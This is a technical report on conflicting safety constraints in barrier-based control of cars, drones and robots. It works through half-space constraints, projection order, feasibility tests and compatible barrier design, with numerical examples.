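# Conflicting Safety Constraints in Barrier-Based Control

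## How a safety barrier limits a controller's commands

Barrier-based control is a method of keeping a machine safe by limiting the commands its controller may give at each moment. The designer writes each safety requirement as a function of the machine's state, and a short calculation turns that function into an inequality that the command must satisfy. Engineers have applied the method to cars, drones and walking robots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests on a modified F-16 fighter jet, in which the method enforced limits on g-force, altitude and where the jet could fly.

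A car that must keep clear of obstacles and stay in its lane can usually do both. If a parked van juts into the lane, a slow car can still meet both requirements by braking. A car that is going too fast to stop can miss the van only by crossing the line, so a controller that must meet both requirements has no command to choose from. In the terms of *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025), the set of admissible commands is empty, and an optimiser finds no solution just when the car most needs one.

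Simulations suggest that constraints for avoiding an obstacle and staying in a lane can conflict badly. In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) ran several neural-network driving controllers with built-in safety constraints past obstacles, 100 runs each. With constraints for both the obstacle and the lane, a controller named BarrierNet stayed in its lane throughout but crashed in every run, and another, ABNet, crashed in 75 runs. Without the lane constraints, neither crashed, but both spent about 30% of the time outside the lane. A third controller, DFBNet, however, never crashed in either setting, though it was out of its lane for more than a third of the time in both.

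### From a requirement to a half-space

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine now, such as its position, heading and speed. The command u is the list of numbers that the controller sets, such as steering and acceleration. The standard model of how they interact is

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the change that would happen under a zero command, and g(x) describes how the command adds to it. The command enters only by multiplication with g(x), never squared or inside another function, and the rest of the method depends on this.

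A barrier (in full, a "control barrier function") is a function b(x) that is at least zero exactly when one safety requirement is met. For an obstacle centred at p₀ with required clearance R, a usual choice is b = |p − p₀|² − R², where p is the machine's position. For a lane edge, b can be the remaining distance to the edge.

If b starts at or above zero, what keeps it there? A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s gives the minimum: b must not be falling at the moment it reaches zero. That is hard to build a controller on, because it restricts nothing until the machine is already at the limit. Forbidding b to fall anywhere would be safe but absurdly strict, since a car could then never get closer to anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between the two:

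ḃ ≥ −α(b)

Here α is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(b) = κb, where κ is a positive constant. Then b can shrink no faster than exponentially, b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−κt), so it may approach zero but never crosses it. A large κ lets the machine approach the limit quickly, while a small κ restrains it when it is still far from the limit.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the field, explains that any suitably smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the machine safe for as long as the motion is defined. If noise or a modelling error pushes b below zero, the same inequality forces b to rise again. Conversely, if the safe states form a closed and bounded set and some controller can keep the machine inside it, then b satisfies the condition there for some choice of α. So in principle the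 condition doesn't exclude any requirement that a controller could meet.

The limit on commands follows from the chain rule. The rate of change of b is ∇b·ẋ, where ∇b is the gradient of b, the direction in which b grows fastest as the state changes. Substituting the model for ẋ gives

ḃ = ∇b·f(x) + (∇b·g(x))u

Requiring this to be at least −α(b), and moving everything without u to the right-hand side, gives

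A·u ≥ c, with A = ∇b·g(x) and c = −∇b·f(x) − α(b)

At any one moment, A and c are constant. If the command has two components, the inequality draws a straight line across the plane of possible commands and allows everything on one side of it. With more components, the boundary is a flat surface. In either case, the allowed side is called a half-space. The vector A, the constraint normal, is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the allowed side, in the direction of command that most improves the barrier. The number c sets the boundary's position. The boundary turns and shifts as the machine moves, but it stays straight or flat even when an obstacle is round or a road curves.

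Each safety requirement restricts the controller to a half-space of commands, so with several requirements it must find a command that lies in all of the half-spaces. The command must also stay within the limits of the motors, brakes or steering. Barriers are jointly feasible at a given state if at least one command within those limits meets all of their conditions.

### The safety filter

Most machines already have a controller that does the job they are for, and its designers would rather not rebuild it. A safety filter sits between that controller and the machine. It takes the proposed command u₀ and changes it as little as possible:

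minimise ½|u − u₀|² subject to Aᵢ·u ≥ cᵢ for every barrier i

An optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for control. If u₀ already meets every constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Because of this separation, the original controller does not need to be reliable or even good. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a test that deliberately used a poor controller, a driving policy that had not finished training. In four simulated traffic scenarios, the policy hit the road boundaries an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times without the filter. With the filter, it did not hit them in any of the scenarios.

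In practice, the solver may miss its deadline or make numerical errors, and certifying it for every flight scenario is difficult, as Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. They derive explicit formulas that replace much of the solving. But both these formulas and the safety guarantee for several barriers at once assume that the quadratic program has a solution at every state of interest. This assumption can fail even when each barrier is sound alone, because the half-spaces may not overlap, and a better solver can't fix that.

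With a single barrier and no limits on the command, a formula gives the answer directly. The shortest way from a point to a straight cut is at right angles to it, so the new command must have the form u₀ + λA. It should land exactly on the cut, where A·u = c, which makes λ = (c − A·u₀)/|A|². If u₀ is already on the allowed side, λ should be zero. Together:

Π(u₀) = u₀ + [max(0, c − A·u₀) / |A|²] A

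This is the projection of u₀ onto the half-space. It works whenever A is not zero.

For example, a small vehicle's command could be its velocity in metres per second, with the forward component first and the leftward component second. Here f is zero and g leaves the command unchanged, so A is ∇b. An obstacle's centre is 4 m ahead and 3 m to the left, so it is 5 m away, and the required clearance is 4 m.

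- The barrier is b = 5² − 4² = 9.
- The constraint normal is A = 2(p − p₀) = (−8, −6), which points backwards and to the right, away from the obstacle.
- With κ = 1, c = −9.
- The controller proposes u₀ = (2, 0), straight ahead, which would take the vehicle within 3 m of the centre. Here A·u₀ = −16, which falls short of −9 by 7.
- Since |A|² = 100, the correction is 0.07 × (−8, −6) = (−0.56, −0.42).

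The filtered command is (1.44, −0.42), so the vehicle slows down and drifts to the right. If the designer had chosen κ = 2, the limit would have been −18, and the filter would have let the original command through until the vehicle was closer.

### When the command acts through the second derivative

Real cars do not take velocity as a command. In the simplified cruise-control problem of Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, b is the gap to the car in front minus the minimum gap, and the command is acceleration. The rate of change of b is the difference between the two cars' speeds, which the present acceleration does not affect. So A = 0, and the inequality places no limit on the command at all. A high-order barrier gets round this by differentiating again. It defines ψ = ḃ + α₁b, treats ψ as a barrier in its own right, and requires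 ψ̇ + α₂ψ ≥ 0. With constant α₁ and α₂ this becomes

b̈ + (α₁ + α₂)ḃ + α₁α₂b ≥ 0

The acceleration again enters b̈ only through multiplication, so the constraint is still a half-space A·u ≥ c, and the same filter and projection apply. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) considers a drone steering round a circular obstacle and obtains the same normal as in the example above, A = 2(p − p₀), but c now depends on velocity as well as position.

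The drawback is a smaller region of guaranteed safety. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only states where both b and ψ are at least zero, so a machine still outside the obstacle but closing too fast has no guarantee. Xiao and Belta give the extreme case, in which the gap is exactly at its minimum and still shrinking, so ψ is negative whatever α₁ the designer picks. Acceleration limits add to the problem because a drone may need more braking than its rotors can give. In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the filter kept the drone at or just outside the required clearance, where the unfiltered controller had cut into it by about 1.4 to 1.6 m, but too tight an acceleration limit could leave the quadratic program without a solution.

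### Ranking the constraints

The car in its lane has three barriers, one each for the obstacle, the left edge and the right edge. If they are not jointly feasible, the controller must relax at least one, and the designer can decide in advance which. Arnström and Garofalo give the example of a complete ranking in which avoiding collisions comes first, staying on the road second and keeping to the speed limit third. The familiar division into hard constraints, which must hold, and soft ones, which a controller may violate for a penalty, is a ranking with two levels.

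Wong and colleagues rank only some of their constraints. In their driving task, avoiding the obstacle takes priority over staying within either lane edge, but neither edge takes priority over the other. That seems reasonable on a closed test road, where leaving the lane on the left is no better or worse than leaving it on the right. On a public road with oncoming traffic on one side, a designer might well want to rank one edge above the other.

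A ranking of this kind is a partial order. It obeys two rules: no constraint outranks itself, and if the obstacle outranks the lane edges and the edges outrank a speed preference, then the obstacle outranks the speed preference too. Some pairs may have no ranking. A set in which no two constraints are ranked against each other is an antichain, and here the two edges form one. A linear extension is a complete ordering that agrees with every ranking in the partial order. Three constraints can be put in six orders, but only two of them agree with the driving example. From lowest priority to highest, they are

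- left edge, right edge, obstacle
- right edge, left edge, obstacle

Two constraints can be unranked without being equally important. Suppose a designer ranks the obstacle above the left edge but does not rank a noise limit against either. If unranked constraints were equally important, the noise limit would be as important as both the obstacle and the left edge. Those two would then be equally important, which contradicts the designer's ranking.

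A linear extension gives a controller a definite order in which to apply its constraints. In sequential projection, the controller projects the proposed command onto one constraint's half-space, projects the result onto the next, and continues through the list once. Each projection can undo an earlier one, so only the last constraint is certain to be satisfied. This report therefore **projects higher-priority constraints later**. This order is easy to reverse by mistake, since people usually deal with the most important thing first. Arnström and Garofalo's method does put the most important constraint first, because in that method each constraint narrows the choice left to those after it.

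Wong and colleagues tested the effect of applying the projections in the wrong order. When they applied the obstacle projection last, their car had no crashes in 100 runs but spent 32% of the time outside its lane. Applying the lane-edge projection last kept the car in its lane throughout, but it crashed in 59 runs.

Suppose the right lane edge is 0.3 m to the right of the small vehicle in the earlier example. With κ = 1, the vehicle may drift rightwards at no more than 0.3 m/s. The proposed command (2, 0) satisfies this limit, so projecting onto the edge's half-space first changes nothing. Projecting onto the obstacle's half-space then gives (1.44, −0.42), which breaks the edge's limit. The reverse order gives (1.44, −0.30), which respects the edge's limit but breaks the obstacle's. The command (1.35, −0.30) meets both limits, and a quadratic program with both constraints finds it. A single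 pass of projections can therefore violate one constraint even when both can be met. Telling such a case from a real conflict requires examining the directions of the two normals.

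## Two hazards in a plane: three tests for conflict

In the lane example, the normals for the obstacle and the edge, (−8, −6) and (0, 1), have an inner product of −6, so they are more than 90 degrees apart. That is why the second projection undid the first. It doesn't follow that the requirements conflict, and here they don't. Three tests are easy to run together:

- The sign of A₁·A₂. If it is negative, the normals are opposing.
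- Non-interference. It holds if projecting onto either constraint never breaks the other when the command already met it.
- Joint feasibility, as defined earlier.

The sign depends only on the two directions, while the other tests can also depend on c₁ and c₂. Joint feasibility requires only one permitted command that meets both constraints, whereas non-interference must hold for every command from which a projection could start.

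A point robot on a flat floor is enough to distinguish the three tests. Its command u is its velocity, ẋ = u, in metres per second, with the eastward component first and the northward second. The proposed command is (0, 0), so without a filter the robot stands still.

Fixed hazards cannot create a conflict for such a robot. With f = 0, the offset c is −α(b), which is zero or less at every safe state, so standing still meets every condition. Conflict therefore requires moving hazards. Suppose a long wall 1 m west of the robot advances east at 2 m/s. The barrier b is the distance to the wall's face, so ḃ = u₁ − 2. With κ = 1, the condition ḃ ≥ −b becomes u₁ ≥ 1, which gives A₁ = (1, 0) and c₁ = 1. The robot must move east at 1 m/s or more, though the wall may still gain on it. A second wall at the same distance and speed has c₂ = 1, and its normal A₂ points in the direction that wall is advancing.

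Four choices of the second constraint, all with A₁ = (1, 0), give four different combinations of answers:

| A₂ | c₁, c₂ | A₁·A₂ | Non-interference | Jointly feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1, 1 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1, 1 | −0.6 | no | yes, without command limits |
| (−1, 0) | −1, −1 | −1 | yes | yes |
| (−1, 0) | 1, 0 | −1 | no | no |

### Normals at most 90 degrees apart

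If the second wall comes from the south-west, A₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the two walls drive the robot in broadly similar directions. Projecting (0, 0) onto the first constraint gives (1, 0). At that point A₂·u = 0.6, which is 0.4 below the required 1, so projecting onto the second constraint adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.24, 0.32). Projecting in the reverse order gives (0.6, 0.8) and then (1, 0.8). Both final commands satisfy both constraints.

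This works for any number of constraints, provided that Aᵢ·Aⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair and no normal is zero. Projecting onto constraint j changes the command from u to u + λAⱼ, where λ is zero or positive. For any other constraint i,

Aᵢ·(u + λAⱼ) = Aᵢ·u + λ(Aᵢ·Aⱼ) ≥ Aᵢ·u

So a projection never lowers the left-hand side of any constraint. Once the controller has projected onto a constraint, the command satisfies it and still does after every later projection. After one pass through all the constraints, the command therefore lies in every half-space.

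The proof does not use the offsets, so the constraints are jointly feasible however demanding each one is, provided that no two normals oppose each other and the command is unbounded. Wong and colleagues' condition for non-interference requires both a non-negative inner product and overlapping half-spaces. The overlap requirement is redundant for non-zero normals, because a single pass always finds a command in the overlap. Zero normals must be excluded because no command can meet the constraint if A = 0 and c is positive.

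A single pass can end in the overlap without making the smallest correction. In the example, a quadratic program with both constraints gives (1, 0.5), which has length 1.12. A single pass in either order ends at a command of length 1.28, about 15% longer. The first projection supplies all the eastward speed that the first wall requires, and the second adds more as a side effect. The procedure never removes the excess, and a further pass would change nothing because the command already meets both constraints. If the normals are exactly perpendicular, the side effect disappears, and a pass in either order gives the quadratic program's answer.

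### Normals more than 90 degrees apart

If the second wall comes from the south-east instead, A₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The first wall drives the robot east, and the second drives it north and west. Projecting onto the first constraint gives (1, 0) again, but now A₂·u = −0.6, which is 1.6 below the required value. Projecting that result onto the second constraint gives (0.04, 1.28), which removes almost all of the eastward speed and breaks the first constraint by 0.96. The reverse order ends at (1, 0.8), which breaks the second constraint by the same amount.

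Yet (1, 2) meets both constraints exactly. The walls form a closing wedge that is open to the north, so the robot can escape by moving north fast enough. Neither wall alone requires a speed of more than 1 m/s, so neither projection gives a velocity as large as (1, 2).

Repeating the pass does converge to this command. Suppose the current command is (1, 2 − e), which meets the first constraint exactly but has a northward speed that is too low by e. Projecting onto the second constraint gives (1 − 0.48e, 2 − 0.36e), and projecting back onto the first gives (1, 2 − 0.36e). Each round trip therefore multiplies the gap by 0.36, the square of A₁·A₂. From (1, 0), the gap falls from 2 to 0.72, 0.26, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. It never reaches zero, so a controller that stops early should leave a small margin.

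Repeated projections onto overlapping half-spaces converge to a command in the overlap, but it may not be the one closest to the original proposal. Dykstra's algorithm converges to the closest one. It stores each correction and removes it before projecting onto the same constraint again. The controller of Wong and colleagues makes only a single pass, so it cannot correct errors that arise when one projection interferes with another.

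Non-interference fails for every opposing pair whose normals are not exactly opposite. Because the two boundaries cross, there is always a command that lies on the boundary of constraint 2 and breaks constraint 1. Projecting it onto constraint 1 adds a positive multiple of A₁, which lowers A₂·u below c₂ and breaks constraint 2. If the command starts well inside the second half-space, the same projection might not break constraint 2. So whether a controller has this problem in practice depends on the commands it receives.

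Opposing normals also make a joint solution more expensive. For two normals of length 1 with c₁ = c₂ = 1, the shortest command that meets both has length

√(2 / (1 + A₁·A₂))

This is 1.41 for perpendicular normals and 2.24 for the closing wedge. At 170 degrees it is about 11.5, although each constraint alone needs only 1. Repeated passes also slow down, since a round trip at that angle removes only 3% of the gap.

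A real robot's speed limits can make the two constraints conflict. Suppose neither component of the command may exceed 1.5 m/s in either direction. The first constraint requires u₁ ≥ 1, so the largest value of A₂·u the robot can reach is 0.6, at u = (1, 1.5), but the second constraint requires at least 1. Each constraint is still easy to meet alone, but the pair is jointly feasible only if the northward limit is at least 2 m/s.

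### Exactly opposite normals

With A₂ = (−1, 0), the boundaries are parallel, so the offsets determine whether the constraints conflict. Take a corridor with fixed walls 1 m to the west and 1 m to the east. With κ = 1, the constraints are u₁ ≥ −1 and u₁ ≤ 1. Projecting a command that is too far west moves it to u₁ = −1, which is well within the eastern limit, and the same holds in the other direction. The constraints do not interfere, even though their normals are opposite. They therefore don't need to be ranked or merged, although Wong and colleagues infer that constraints with opposing normals must be.

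Suppose instead that the robot is already touching the eastern wall while the western one advances at 2 m/s from 1 m away, as before. The constraints are u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ ≤ 0, and no command satisfies both. Projecting onto one violates the other, so repeated projections alternate between the two boundaries forever.

Choosing κ = 2 would remove this conflict only temporarily. It lowers c₁ to zero, so the robot may stand still, but c₁ becomes positive again as soon as the wall comes closer. Retuning α shifts the boundary of a half-space without rotating it, because α appears in c and not in A. Retuning can therefore change whether two constraints are jointly feasible at a given state, but not whether their normals oppose each other.

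When their normals are exactly opposite, two constraints are non-interfering if and only if they are jointly feasible. If the half-spaces overlap, even in a single line, projecting a point in one onto the other gives a point in the overlap. Two constraints with non-zero normals are therefore non-interfering if and only if their normals are at most 90 degrees apart, or are exactly opposite and the half-spaces overlap.

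The literature uses the term inconsistently. In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) call barriers "non-interfering" if the inner product of their normals is non-negative, so the corridor walls interfere by that definition.

### Three constraints and the weighting test

Checking every pair is not enough. Let three walls close in from directions 120 degrees apart, with normals (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), and let c = 1 for each. The robot can meet any two of the constraints by moving at 2 m/s straight towards the third wall. It cannot meet all three. Adding the conditions together gives

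(A₁ + A₂ + A₃)·u ≥ 3

and the three normals add up to zero, so the left-hand side is zero for every command. Repeated passes don't settle here either. They approach a loop of three commands, each of which meets one constraint exactly and breaks the other two. If the walls were slower or further away, so that the three offsets added up to zero or less, some command would meet all three.

The same reasoning gives a test for any number of constraints. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, prove that barriers without command limits are jointly feasible at a state exactly when the following holds there:

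for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0, if Σ λᵢAᵢ = 0 then Σ λᵢcᵢ ≤ 0

In words, whenever a non-negative weighting cancels the normals, the same weighting of the offsets must give at most zero.

One direction follows from the addition just used. If some command u meets every constraint, multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results gives (Σ λᵢAᵢ)·u ≥ Σ λᵢcᵢ. When the weighted normals sum to zero, the left-hand side is zero, so the right-hand side can't be positive.

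The other direction says that every conflict has a weighting that exposes it. Molnar and Ames use Lagrange duality, but there is also a geometric way to see it. For each command, list the margins Aᵢ·u − cᵢ, one per constraint, and treat the list as a point in a space with one axis per constraint. As u runs over all commands, these points fill a flat surface such as a line or a plane. The constraints are jointly feasible if this surface touches the region where every coordinate is at least zero. If it misses the region, a flat boundary separates the two. The coefficients of that boundary are the weights λᵢ. They satisfy Σ λᵢsᵢ ≥ 0 for every point s in the region, which is possible only if no weight is negative. On the surface, they make the weighted margin

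(Σ λᵢAᵢ)·u − Σ λᵢcᵢ

negative for every command. If Σ λᵢAᵢ were anything but zero, a long enough command in that direction would make the expression positive. So the normals cancel, and what remains is −Σ λᵢcᵢ < 0, which violates the test.

If the normals of two constraints point along different lines, only zero weights cancel them, so the pair is always jointly feasible without command limits, even if the normals are opposing. The opening lane example is such a pair. If the normals are exactly opposite and of length 1, equal weights cancel them, and the test for joint feasibility becomes c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0. The corridor passes with a sum of −2, while the robot caught against the eastern wall fails with a sum of 1.

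The test has to include cases where some of the weights are zero. Otherwise, adding a harmless third constraint to the robot's two incompatible ones could hide the conflict. If the third normal pointed north, no three positive weights would make the normals cancel, so the test would have nothing to check.

Limits on single components of the command fit into the same test, because each of them is itself a half-space. In the closing wedge, u₂ ≤ 1.5 has the normal (0, −1) and the offset −1.5. The weights 0.6, 1 and 0.8 cancel the three normals:

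0.6 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0, −1) = (0, 0)

The same weighting of the offsets gives 0.6 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.4, which is positive, so the constraints conflict. If the northward limit is L instead of 1.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.8L, which falls to zero at L = 2, as found earlier.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) applies the test to quantities that must stay within a range, such as a drone's height between a floor and a ceiling. The two normals are exactly opposite. The drone's current motion affects both offsets with opposite signs, so its effects cancel in the sum, leaving −α₁ times the distance between floor and ceiling, where α₁ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Since the ceiling is above the floor, the sum is negative and the pair is jointly feasible. The argument still works for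 several such quantities if no quantity's normal is a linear combination of the others', because the normals then cancel only when each floor has the same weight as its own ceiling. The result assumes unlimited commands, though a drone's thrust is limited.

Helly's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, lets a designer find conflicts among many constraints by checking only small subsets. If a collection of half-spaces in the plane has no command in common, then some two or three of them already have none in common. For a command with m components, the number is at most m + 1. Any conflict for a car with steering and acceleration commands can therefore be explained by at most three constraints, if each command limit counts as a constraint.

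### Command limits when the normals agree

The guarantee for non-opposing normals fails once commands have limits. Breeden and Panagou show this with a point robot that drives into a corner where two straight walls meet. The robot commands its acceleration, and each component must lie between −1 and 1. In one version, the constraint normals are (−1, −0.75) and (−1, 0.75), which are less than 90 degrees apart. Each barrier lets the robot approach its wall at up to the highest speed from which it could still stop in time by using both acceleration components fully. When the robot heads straight for the corner at that speed, avoiding the first wall requires the acceleration (−1, −1), and avoiding the second requires (−1, 1). The robot could avoid either wall alone, but no permitted command avoids both.

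The paper's remedy is to design each barrier as if the robot were weaker than it is. In this example, each barrier is designed for accelerations whose two components have absolute values summing to at most about 0.83. The robot then has to slow down earlier, and at the corresponding state the command (−0.83, 0) satisfies the constraints for both walls. The general theorem covers any number of barriers with non-negative inner products. If the limit is on the length of the command, dividing that limit by √m when designing each barrier is enough.

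The square root comes from the Pythagorean theorem. For each of two barriers, the shortest command that satisfies it points along that barrier's normal. If we add to the longer command only the part of the other that is perpendicular to it, the sum satisfies both barriers, because their normals don't oppose each other. The sum is at most √2 times as long as the longer command. When commands have m components, there are at most m perpendicular parts to add.

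To sharpen the corner, Breeden and Panagou change 0.75 to 1.25, which makes the normals opposing. The same remedy then narrowly fails, because the robot would have to brake at 1.04 along the line to the corner and its limit is 1.

*Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (Trende and Ögren, 2025) measures how well one command can serve several barriers. Its robot also commands acceleration, with magnitude at most u_max. For a single wall, the barrier keeps a braking distance of v²/(2u_max), where v is the speed of approach. This assumes that all of the acceleration is available against that wall. For several walls with fixed directions, the paper takes every weighted average of the unit normals, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and defines ξ as the distance from zero to the nearest average. Accelerating at full strength in the direction of that average gives at least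 ξu_max against every wall at once. If the designer replaces u_max with ξu_max in the braking distances, the barriers are jointly feasible at every state that is safe under all of them.

For two perpendicular walls, ξ = 1/√2, so the robot must allow about 1.4 times the braking distance. For the normals of the closing wedge, ξ is 0.45 and the factor is 2.2. If some weighting cancels the normals, one of the averages is zero, so ξ = 0 and the method gives no guarantee. ξ thus measures how close the normals are to cancelling, and the weighting test checks for the same cancellation. Trende and Ögren remark that many papers overlook this problem, although it matters in any building where walls meet.

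These rules are for designing barriers in advance. At a single state, a small optimisation can check directly for conflict. In *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2022) compute the largest margin with which one permitted command meets every condition, and a negative margin means the conditions conflict.

### Why state gradients can mislead

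The tests above use the constraint normals, A = ∇b·g(x), and because of g, the angle between two normals can differ from the angle between the barriers' gradients. A map of the hazards is therefore not enough to judge a conflict. If two hazards both lie behind the robot, moving forward helps with both and the gradients point in similar directions, but the normals may still point in different directions.

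The gradients (1, −0.5) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 0.5, so they agree. If the second component of the command has twice as much effect as the first, with g = diag(1, 2), the normals are (1, −1) and (1, 2), and their inner product is −1. The gradients agree in the first component and disagree in the second. Because g doubles the second component of both vectors, the disagreement counts four times as much in the inner product.

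In an appendix, Wong and colleagues give two conditions under which this cannot happen. They write q for the machine's configuration, such as its position or joint angles, and g_q for the part of g through which the command changes q.

- C1, aligned repulsive directions: ∇_q bᵢ · ∇_q bⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair. The directions that lead away from the hazards do not oppose each other.
- C2, control-channel isotropy: g_q g_qᵀ = γ(x)I, where γ(x) is positive and I is the identity matrix. The command acts equally strongly in every direction of the configuration space.

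Their lemma states that C1 and C2 together imply Aᵢ·Aⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair. The proof takes one line. Writing the gradients as rows,

Aᵢ·Aⱼ = ∇_q bᵢ g_q g_qᵀ (∇_q bⱼ)ᵀ = γ(x) (∇_q bᵢ · ∇_q bⱼ) ≥ 0

C2 makes the middle matrix, g gᵀ, a positive multiple of the identity, and C1 makes the rest of the product non-negative. The example with g = diag(1, 2) satisfies C1 but not C2, because g gᵀ = diag(1, 4) is not a multiple of the identity.

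Wong and colleagues note that C2 holds exactly for a robot that commands its velocity directly, and only approximately for many others. They also allow a looser version, in which g_q g_qᵀ approximately preserves angles. How much approximation is acceptable depends on the gradients. If the strongest and weakest effects in g_q g_qᵀ are γ_max and γ_min, the normals cannot oppose each other as long as the cosine of the angle between the gradients is at least

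(γ_max − γ_min) / (γ_max + γ_min)

For diag(1, 4) this is 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. The two gradients in the example are about 72 degrees apart.

A wheeled robot that commands its forward acceleration and turning rate has this kind of imbalance. At speed v, a turning rate ω produces a sideways acceleration of vω, so in the robot's own forward and sideways directions, the matrix that turns commands into accelerations is diag(1, v). At 2 m/s, this is the matrix from the example. At 5 m/s, only gradients within about 23 degrees of each other are guaranteed to give non-opposing normals. When the robot stands still, turning has no immediate effect on its acceleration, so a hazard directly to one side has a normal of zero. Wong and colleagues use this model for a navigation task that they say they designed to satisfy their conditions. For the acceleration constraints, however, C2 holds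 exactly only at a speed of 1 in whatever units the model uses.

The sign test is limited because its result depends on the units of the command. Suppose an engineer rescales the command in the example so that its second component is twice the old one. The robot, the hazards and the set of commands that meet both constraints stay the same, although the commands are written in different numbers. But g is now the identity matrix, and the normals no longer oppose each other. Joint feasibility therefore does not depend on the choice of units, but the sign of A₁·A₂ does, and so does the result of a single pass of projections. When a command combines a steering rate with an acceleration, no natural choice of units settles whether two hazards "really" oppose each other.

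## Lane edges, cruise control and spacecraft: barriers designed to be compatible

No controller can satisfy all of a machine's constraints in a state where they conflict, but designers can often choose barriers that keep the machine out of such states. The simplest case is a pair of limits on one quantity, such as the two edges of a lane or a drone's minimum and maximum altitude. The two constraints have exactly opposite normals, so whether they conflict depends only on their offsets, which the designer can partly control.

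### Upper and lower limits on one quantity

Suppose a quantity y must stay between y_min and y_max, and the command acts on its second derivative, as a drone's thrust acts on its height. Each limit then needs a high-order barrier, whose two gains are here called k and κ. If both limits use the same gains, their conditions confine a single number to an interval:

−kκ(y − y_min) ≤ ÿ + (k + κ)ẏ ≤ kκ(y_max − y)

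The interval is kκ(y_max − y_min) wide at every state, so it is never empty. The weighting test gave the same result earlier for a drone's floor and ceiling.

Cohen and colleagues extend this to a machine with as many limited quantities, or outputs, as commands. The command enters each second derivative ÿᵢ through a row of numbers Bᵢ, and the rows form a square matrix B. They assume that B is invertible, so exactly one command produces any given set of second derivatives, and the machine can steer its outputs independently. One can therefore satisfy every constraint by picking a value inside each interval and solving for the command that produces all of them. The paper also covers outputs that respond to the command through a first, third or higher derivative.

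For the safety guarantee to apply, the quadratic program must have a solution at every state, and the filter's command must not jump as the state changes. If it did, the equations of motion might not have a unique solution. Cohen and colleagues also rule out such jumps. An output cannot be at both ends of its interval at once, so at most one constraint from each pair is binding. The normals of the binding constraints are therefore linearly independent, which keeps the solution of the quadratic program from jumping.

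The filter becomes simple if it measures a change of command by its effect on the outputs, |B(u − u₀)|², instead of by |u − u₀|². Under this measure, the normals of different outputs are perpendicular, so correcting one output does not change the others. The filter then only has to clamp each output's second derivative to its interval. It needs no optimiser on board, which is useful in aerospace, where requirements often prohibit running one in the control loop.

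The paper's simulated drone moves in a vertical plane and has two commands, total thrust and a turning moment. Thrust changes the height in proportion to the cosine of the tilt, so B stops being invertible when the drone is on its side. The tilt therefore needs its own limits and becomes the second output. A controller repeatedly sent the drone towards targets outside the permitted range, but the filter kept both height and tilt within their limits. However, the tilt never came near 90 degrees, and using the second output for tilt left none for the horizontal position.

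A second simulation avoids this by treating the drone as a point that commands its own acceleration. The filter could then keep it inside a rectangle, even when the targets drew it into the corners, where two constraints were binding at once. A separate controller converted the accelerations into thrust and tilt, so the guarantee holds only if the real drone tracks the commanded accelerations closely enough. Neither version accounts for command limits, and a steeply tilted drone might need far more thrust than its rotors can produce to stay above its floor.

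### Two edges with different gains

The argument above gave both limits the same gains. Kim, Diagne and Krstić (2025), in *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries*, show why equal gains matter. They call two barriers parallel if their sum is constant, like the distances to the two sides of a corridor. If the command acts on the first derivative and both barriers use the rate κ, the width of the permitted interval is κ times the constant sum, so the interval is never empty. If the command acts on a higher derivative, the designer has to build new barriers ψ from the old ones, and these stay parallel only if both sides use the same gain k.

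Take a car in a lane with |y| ≤ 1, where y is its position in metres to the left of the centre, v is its sideways velocity and the command u is its sideways acceleration. The left and right edges give

ψ₁ = −v + k₁(1 − y)

ψ₂ = v + k₂(1 + y)

The filter requires ψ̇₁ ≥ −κψ₁ and ψ̇₂ ≥ −κψ₂. Let k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5, so that the car may approach the right edge much faster than the left. It is in the centre of the lane and moving right at 2 m/s. Both ψ₁ and ψ₂ are then 3, comfortably positive, and the conditions become

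u ≤ 2 + 3κ (left edge)

u ≥ 10 − 3κ (right edge)

With κ = 1, the left edge requires u ≤ 5 and the right edge requires u ≥ 7, so no command satisfies both. With κ = 2, any u between 4 and 8 satisfies both. The smallest κ that works at this state is 4/3.

The left edge restricts the car even though the car is moving away from it, because ψ₁ counts this velocity as part of the safety margin. Slowing the drift to the right reduces that margin, and with κ = 1 the margin may fall by only 3 per second. Meanwhile, the large k₂ has let the car approach the right edge so fast that it now has to accelerate hard to the left. The car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and a steady 2 m/s² would stop it exactly at the right edge, so neither edge is dangerous and the conflict comes entirely from the tuning.

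At any state, the two conditions are jointly feasible exactly when

κ(ψ₁ + ψ₂) ≥ (k₁ − k₂)v

If k₁ = k₂ = k, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is 2kκ, so no positive κ can create a conflict. The two edges can use different values of κ, as long as neither ψ is negative. Two lane edges with equal k therefore do not need to be ranked, at least while the command is unlimited.

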